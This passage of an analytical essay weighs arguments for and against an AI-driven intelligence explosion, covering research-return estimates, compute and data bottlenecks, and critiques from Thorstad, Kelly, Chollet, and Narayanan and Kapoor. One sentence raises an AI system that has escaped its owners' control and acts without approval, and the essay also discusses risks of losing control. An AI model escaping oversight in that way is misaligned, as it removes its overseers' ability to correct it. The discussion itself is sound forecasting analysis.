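The derivation above assumed that AI does all the research and that better algorithms translate directly into more labour. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers research done by a mixture of people and machines. They trace every route by which an increase in algorithmic efficiency leads to further increases. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the routes add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

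In their basic model, existing ideas affect the search for new ones both directly and by making AI systems more capable. Suppose the direct effect has a strength of 0.2. Suppose also that 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable on some scale, and that 1 per cent more capability adds 0.3 per cent to the rate of discovery. The indirect effect is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, and the total is 0.8, so progress fades. If 1 per cent more capability instead adds 0.5 per cent to the rate of discovery, the total is 1.2, and progress speeds up.

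The condition r > 1 is a special case of this. With full automation, the direct effect has strength 1 − β and the route through labour has strength λ, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β.

These elasticities can change, so a self-sustaining acceleration may end soon after it begins. Suppose the computing needed to train an AI system consists of two equal parts, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that part to nothing, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Ord similarly warns that measurements over a limited period cannot establish that an explosion is under way, because that depends on how the elasticities behave later.

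### Why full automation is not enough

Good assumed that once machines could design better machines, the explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote his "unquestionably" as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an explosion. In their model it isn't, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines multiply, or the loop may stall for lack of something that better algorithms do not provide. In the formula, full automation means that L grows in proportion to A, but it does not determine λ or β, so r can be 0.7 even in a laboratory with no human researchers. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r above 1, based on limited data, while a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are still too weak today.

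Acceleration doesn't require full automation. The sum can pass 1 while people still do part of the work, if AI systems strengthen the loop enough.

Even if the condition fails, automation could still cause a sudden and very large change. Suppose r is again 0.7, with β at 1, and AI multiplies a laboratory's research labour by a hundred on the day it takes over. The laboratory immediately makes about 25 times as much progress per month (100^0.7). After that, each doubling of efficiency takes 23 per cent longer than the last, but the laboratory gets through about fifteen doublings before it slows to near its old pace. Those fifteen take less time than four did before automation, and they raise efficiency more than 30,000-fold. The example ignores any shortage of chips for experiments, so it probably overstates the gain.

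### Software and chips

In the oldest mathematical version of the loop, from 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing the work that keeps computing speeds doubling every two years. Once speeds have doubled, these systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a machine could think faster without thinking better. If each generation were both twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both become infinite after four years.

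One practical problem with Solomonoff's loop is that faster designers don't speed up factory construction. Chip companies also need ever more researchers and money to keep doubling chip speeds. Ord notes that developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

A feedback loop through software does not depend on factories. When AI researchers find a better algorithm, a company can use the improved system for research almost at once, on chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason. Ord notes that an AI system could rewrite its "scaffold", the ordinary program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But he expects such quick improvements to run out soon unless the underlying model changes too. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and the training itself can last three months or more.

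Software can improve quickly, but only as far as existing chips allow, and the new chips that would remove this limit take longer to develop. An explosion through software alone would be more sudden than one that relied on better chips, leaving governments less time to notice and respond.

In a third loop, better AI systems earn more revenue, which companies spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening inside AI companies. In principle, the loop could keep progress accelerating even if nobody found a better algorithm. At present, though, the companies fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue, so their budgets depend largely on what investors expect. Investors who believe a forecast of an intelligence explosion therefore fund some of the chips that would help to bring one about.

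## Objections from diminishing returns and scarce inputs

An intelligence explosion requires the returns to research effort, r, to stay above 1 while AI improves enormously. David Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect this. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects only to the claim about growth, and thinks it should be uncontroversial that this claim is false.

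### The burden of proof

Thorstad considers a long period of accelerating growth so unlikely in advance that people who predict one need many excellent reasons. He thinks they have offered only a few suggestive reasons.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish in shallow water are caught first, which leaves the deeper, shrewder ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain rather than from the researchers.

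Thorstad then examines the opposing arguments from Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person could have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer. Both replies are fair, and the example can't support a claim about dozens of future generations of machines.

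Bostrom suggests, for example, that once someone has copied a human brain into a computer, programmers could quickly simplify the copy and make it run faster. Thorstad agrees that this could happen but sees no reason to think such gains would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain copies might soon bring diminishing returns.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially.

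Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore stronger against growth over many orders of magnitude than against a burst of growth lasting a few years, which could still be dangerous.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from economists, including Charles Jones, whose formula defines r. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In its most famous case, computer chips, engineers kept doubling density about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register,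 2017), a report on an earlier version of the work, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves productivity roughly every ten years.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found it odd to treat steady exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people.

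The chip figures also give a rough value for r. When research effort and results have both grown at steady rates, r is the number of times results double for each doubling of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little more than four times, so r is about 5. The effort here includes spending on equipment as well as people, so r for people alone would be lower. But r for chips, the standard example of diminishing returns, is still well above the threshold for an explosion.

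Denser chips did not do the research, so the chip industry had no explosion. Companies had to hire more people, and the number of engineers does not double whenever chip density does, though the number of researchers in a fully automated AI laboratory might. The evidence from chips therefore supports Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find, but his conclusion also requires this difficulty to grow faster than the automated workforce. He says his point concerns what a fixed amount of research effort achieves, not how much effort AI systems could supply.

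### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the same ratio for AI itself in computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software had become more efficient.

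Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues report 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. A count of papers about language, for example, misses the computer vision research that contributed much to "residual connections", which today's language models rely on to pass information past some of a network's layers. For a second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, spending on compute by about 3.7 and software efficiency by about 3. Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, gives an r of about 0.96. This estimate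 leaves out what OpenAI learned from outsiders. Outside research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's first set of estimates would mean for a fully automated laboratory:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ (the effect of extra research labour) is 1.40 and β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
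2. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
3. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as it does today, nine doublings take about 17 months.

Within about a year and a half, the laboratory would make as much progress every five weeks as a year brings at today's pace. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if r stays the same and nothing else gets in the way.

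The calculation also depends on a suspiciously high λ of 1.40. At that value, twice as many researchers discover about 2.6 times as much, although people usually duplicate some of one another's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes 17 doublings and about 32 months. Even in the original version, software quality has to rise about 360-fold without r falling.

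Chan and colleagues list other reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates come from years in which computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as teaching a finished model to use tools. Economists also developed the formula for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it applies when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

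### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers and no extra chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments. Whether this stops an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones.

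Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes.

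They then repeated the calculation on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary, even though each computation became cheaper. This time the elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software explosion is plausible in the first case but not in the second.

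The data are not enough to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Nobody publishes how much compute goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, that 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio does not affect the elasticities if the true ratio stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

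Ho and Whitfill also considered a case in between, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Extra researchers then always help, but researchers account for only about a third of research effort and compute for the rest, so every estimate of r is divided by three. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval from 3.21 to 1.07. With this correction, which Ho and Whitfill suggested, the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues derive from these estimates disappears.

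A shortage of compute may still allow a large one-off speed-up in software progress. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a common assumption that researchers and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. On that assumption, an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about twelve days. This limit rules out infinite growth, but governments would still have reason to worry about a speed-up of that size.

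### Algorithms that need big computers

Compute may also matter because some of the best algorithms work well only on a large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called the LSTM. The transformer used compute 7.9 times as efficiently at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficiently at a more demanding level. Some other improvements, such as a better method for adjusting the network during training, helped about equally at every scale.

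If this is typical, past software progress depended partly on growing computing power and would slow on a fixed stock of chips. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check. An automated laboratory would then be short of compute both for finding the best ideas and for using them.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for this pattern conclusive, but they reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge computers because they expected to have huge computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

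Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that further research might improve these predictions. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves. They make experiments cheaper, but they also let the company train a more powerful model for the same money. If experiments have to grow with the size of the best model, the company can afford no more of them than before.

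### Training runs that take months

Even with unlimited chips, a laboratory has to wait for each main training run to finish, which can take months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

The usual reply is that better algorithms save time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that efficiency gains could make training runs and experiments progressively faster. A company could also keep improving a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

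Shortening training runs leaves less of any efficiency gain for improving the model, though. If a laboratory makes training ten times as efficient, it can reproduce its current model in nine days instead of ninety, train for ninety days and get a much better one, or split the gain between speed and quality. An accelerating loop requires each generation to be better and to arrive sooner, so part of every gain has to go toward saving time. Long runs therefore seem more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent it.

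### Something to learn from

AI systems have learned mostly from text that people wrote and from examples that experts prepared. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that outperforms them.

This objection was stronger when companies trained language models almost entirely on human text. In mathematics and programming, systems can now learn from their own successful attempts, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. Much of AI research can also be tested on a computer. An AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In medicine, a system often has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

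A shortage of data might therefore limit which abilities improve without stopping the loop of self-improvement. To keep improving themselves, AI systems need to be good at AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this "narrow" ability could accelerate while broader abilities do not. Progress could then be very rapid in mathematics and software but slow in messier fields, which would fall short of superintelligence. But a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and the broader abilities could then catch up quickly.

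### Tasks that resist automation

A simple calculation illustrates Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If machines can do nine-tenths of a job instantly but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. In AI research, the last tenth might be choosing which questions to ask or working out why a large training run went wrong.

One reply is that the last tenth could shrink. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which progress can accelerate without limit if automation spreads fast enough, even though some tasks always remain for people. The model covers hardware as well as software. They admit that nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much these would hold back the rest.

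Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment published in July 2026 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they had almost stopped finding more.

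Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples. An agent can quickly strip the lower branches, but doing so doesn't help it reach the higher ones. If this holds generally, a million copies of an AI system would soon run out of ideas they could find, and further progress would have to wait for people or a better system. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

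### More kinds of work or cheaper work

The apple-picking problem suggests that r mixes two kinds of progress. An AI system can become able to do more kinds of research task, or it can do the same tasks with less compute. In the standard formula, enough cheap, mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, noting that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

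Tadepalli therefore models research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. AI systems can do some of them, and that share rises as the technology improves. In this model, an explosion happens only if AI both gets cheaper and takes over more tasks fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the overall pace. If AI only gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks eventually limit progress. Automating more tasks without making AI cheaper spreads the same chips over more work, so each task gets less compute.

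For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return similar to r, which has to exceed 1. The paper combines four estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper, the most relevant of which tracks the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Together, the four estimates imply growth of about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale. Research staff grew by about 0.86 on the same scale, and dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07.

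The share of tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI systems do about 60 per cent of the work that people still had to do. This gives a return of 3.45, which is above 1.

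Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range for each input, and 49 per cent of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends heavily on the ranges. The share falls to zero in the fifth of the draws where AI gets cheaper most slowly, and rises to 85 per cent in the fifth where it gets cheaper fastest. Cost was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a firmer result.

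That ranking is surprising, since sceptics usually emphasise the tasks that AI can't do. It depends on the assumption that length is what makes a task hard to automate. If some short tasks need a kind of judgement that AI systems lack, a longer time horizon will not help with them, and the estimate of 3.45 is too high. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be the most serious constraint. But the model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a cheaper way to do that task, so it may understate what such an AI could contribute.

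### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research has to become, each time AI improves by a given amount, for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The threshold follows from two estimates:

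1. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. Each doubling of effort has therefore gone with one doubling of efficiency, which makes the return to research about 1.
2. Doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points to the index. This figure comes from the relation between compute and scores across many models, on the assumption that better software helps as much as more compute.

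To keep up the pace, each doubling of efficiency has to produce another doubling of research effort. So a gain of 4.5 points on the index has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent a point, compounded continuously. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates, and if it adds less, progress slows once companies stop adding people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have needed to be about eleven times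 as productive.

The comparison is rough, and most of its flaws make the 9 per cent too high. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own opinion, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely exaggerated. It also covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research effort. If staff count for a third of that effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent, or about 3 per cent for each of the 16 points.

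The average may also hide a recent rise. If the first ten points made engineers one and a half times as productive and the last six produced the rest of the gain, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point at first and about 16 per cent recently, which is just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the company evidently finds them much more useful than before.

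The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the return to research. Repeating the calculation with other values of r shows how much:

| Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1, the value that Cunningham and colleagues use | 15% |
| 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision | 12% |
| 1.89, their estimate for language models | 8% |

With the last of these values, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. A gain of 3 per cent would not be enough with any of them. The finding that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration is therefore reasonable, but it depends more on how little engineers' time counts in research than on the gap between 9 and 15.

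Companies could replace many of these guesses with measurements. They know how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems for research, but hardly any publish these figures. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could also give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they propose asking research managers instead how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

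## Objections to intelligence as a single quantity and as a source of power

Some critics would deny that history as we know it is about to end even if AI systems sped up AI research and neither diminishing returns nor a shortage of chips and data stopped them. They doubt either that "smarter than humans" means anything definite or that greater intelligence would bring the power to remake the world.

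### Smarter in what respect?

When Anissimov wrote in October 2007 about machines much smarter than the smartest people, Carrico asked what such smartness consists of and "How many dimensions can it have?" In the exchange, which appears with *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, he also wondered why singularitarians took so little interest in the greater intelligence people already show when they cooperate and divide up work. He favoured a basic income partly because it would support citizens who take part in such cooperative networks.

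In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, lists five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and answers each with a "heresy" that he thinks has more evidence behind it.

| Assumption | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
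| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thought |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

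Most of Kelly's argument depends on his first heresy, that intelligence is not a single quantity. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and notes that a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will perform worse than specialised ones. After two centuries of industry, machines outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, most of them unlike ours.

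*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine only has to outperform people. Playing centre field in baseball takes several distinct skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the blogger because they are better at every one of those skills. A reader objected that people know which skills make a good centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. The lack of a list makes it hard to tell when machines have overtaken people in general, but much less hard to tell for a particular job. A machine could therefore qualify as a superintelligence without any single scale of intelligence.

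Kelly's point about trade-offs also applies less to software than to machinery. A machine that combined a racing car with a crane would do both jobs badly, but a program can pass each question to whichever specialised program answers it best.

The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also denies that intelligence is a single linear quantity, and its conclusion raises problems for both sides. It argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that these failures don't show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. But an excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either.

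François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its setting. He described the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most of what people call their intelligence lies outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much.

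Chollet is right that a brilliant person born 20,000 years ago could not have designed a computer. But a mind's setting doesn't fix what it can do, since brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers have designed moon rockets. Today's AI systems also start with much of the setting he describes, because they learn from civilisation's written record and can use many of its tools.

### A society of minds

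A more recent version of this objection treats intelligence as social. In their Science essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a Google research team, call the idea of a single mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect the next jump to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city.

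They also find a kind of society inside individual AI systems. In earlier work they studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning often reads like a debate between several points of view, with questions and corrections. By prompting and strengthening the debate, the researchers showed that it helps explain why such models do better on hard problems. The models began to reason this way when developers rewarded them only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

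This is evidence that debate improves reasoning, but it also shows that one model can conduct the whole debate, which makes a society harder to distinguish from a single mind. Singularitarians have never insisted on a single mind. Vinge's 1993 essay, which Evans and colleagues cite for the idea of the singularity, allowed for large networks that "wake up" together with their users. Recent calculations of an intelligence explosion assume millions of automated researchers working at once. The social view therefore changes how an intelligence explosion would happen more than how large it would be, and Evans and colleagues think one has already begun.

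They are confident that people will remain part of the new society, and they want institutions in which AI systems check one another, as the branches of a government do. But the history they cite is less reassuring, because the growth of human language and culture was also a social intelligence explosion, and every other human species has since died out, for reasons researchers dispute.

### A loop that runs on narrow skill

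Advocates can drop the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and still argue for an intelligence explosion. The loop in which AI systems build better AI systems requires only skill at AI research, whether or not the same systems also get better at running a hospital.

Cunningham and colleagues give a separate condition for the broad ability that affects the rest of the economy. It accelerates only if:

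strength of the research loops + change in usefulness elsewhere > 1

The second term is the percentage by which the effect of efficiency on broad ability changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so that efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes further gains 0.3 per cent less useful outside AI research. The total for broad ability is then 0.9, which is too low for it to accelerate. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, its percentage growth rate is about 58 per cent higher than at the start, while that of broad ability is about 21 per cent lower.

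A shortage of good data in practical fields could have this effect. But Cunningham and colleagues admit that cleanly dividing ability into narrow and broad is a strong simplification.

An advocate can therefore answer Carrico's question by retreating to the claim that the loop needs only research ability, but cannot then assume that its products will cure cancer or overthrow governments. That conclusion also assumes that systems that excel at AI research will soon find out how to train systems that excel at everything else. This is plausible, since AI research is about training AI systems, but it needs its own evidence.

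### What thinking cannot do

Even a system with broad abilities might change the world slowly. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to metabolise, so experiments on ageing take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, so someone still has to check its results against the real process.

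Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about how much a superior mind could learn from very little data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame. Even if that were true, it would still need more evidence to know whether the hypothesis was right. Astronomers testing general relativity had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to measure how much the sun bends starlight.

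A more modest reply is that greater intelligence would make slow experiments more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better judgement raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although no trial would finish sooner. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and objects only to the idea of instant results. He even expects AI to "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century, which puts him closer to the believers than the phrase "cargo cult" suggests. He also allows that he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity is above zero, but he compares it to an asteroid strike, which he thinks people should prepare for without letting it govern everything else.

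### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned this kind of doubt into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes the essay as an answer to those who see AI as the end of work, of history or of human life.

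Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. An intelligence explosion would greatly speed up invention, but innovation and diffusion have their own limits.

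Some of these limits are physical. An AI system might design an excellent robot in an afternoon, but the robot needs motors, the motors need metals, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Institutions impose other limits. A court may accept arguments only from a licensed lawyer, and a medical regulator requires results from real patients. Adoption is slow even when nobody forbids it. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after engineers had rebuilt factories around many small motors.

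Carrico expected institutions to act much more abruptly. In the 2007 exchange, he predicted that the authorities would close the Singularity Institute's laboratory and jail the people involved if it ever came close to building its "Robot God". He thought only corporations and the military would have the resources and permission to build one. He was right about the resources, but companies now announce that they are working on superintelligence, and the authorities have not jailed anyone for it.

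In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. *At a glance*, a list of their later essays, includes the claims that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts and that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. Narayanan defended their theory of AI as normal technology in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (October 2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The episode's makers summarize the theory as the view that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map.

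*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. Critics make the same charge of wish-fulfilment against people who believe in superintelligence, and it refutes neither view.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) gives a more useful reply in *AI is not a normal technology*, reducing the dispute to whether AI will go on acquiring abilities until it can do everything a person can. theahura sees no reason why it should stop, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing any job and then train the next system on the recordings. The blogger considers it almost a tautology that if AI can do every job better, no jobs will be left for humans. But computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still make a living playing chess.

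The reply does expose a weak point in the argument that AI will spread slowly, though. New technologies have spread slowly partly because people had to retrain and old firms had to reorganise. If AI systems could do all the work of a firm, including its management, an entrepreneur could start a new one without retraining anybody. Getting licences, building factories and finding customers would still take time, but much of the usual delay would disappear.

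These limits also delay the benefits of AI more than they protect people from harm. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new system, but a criminal, or an AI system that had escaped its owners' control, would act without it. The theory is therefore a better answer to the promise of abundance than to the warning about losing control. To address that warning, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, a society's ability to adapt to harms it did not foresee.

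It is hard to tell from history whether intelligence brings power in such a case. Anissimov's example of a few thousand Europeans who subdued millions is less simple than he made it sound, because in Mexico the Spanish were helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies, as well as better weapons. This supports Narayanan's view that being clever is not enough, but it also shows that a small group of newcomers can gain power by making itself useful to one side in a local conflict.

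### Theorems and software releases

Results from 2026 show how differently AI performs where thinking is enough and where it isn't. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the model found a counterexample to a decades-old conjecture about infinite-dimensional spaces. Two days later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

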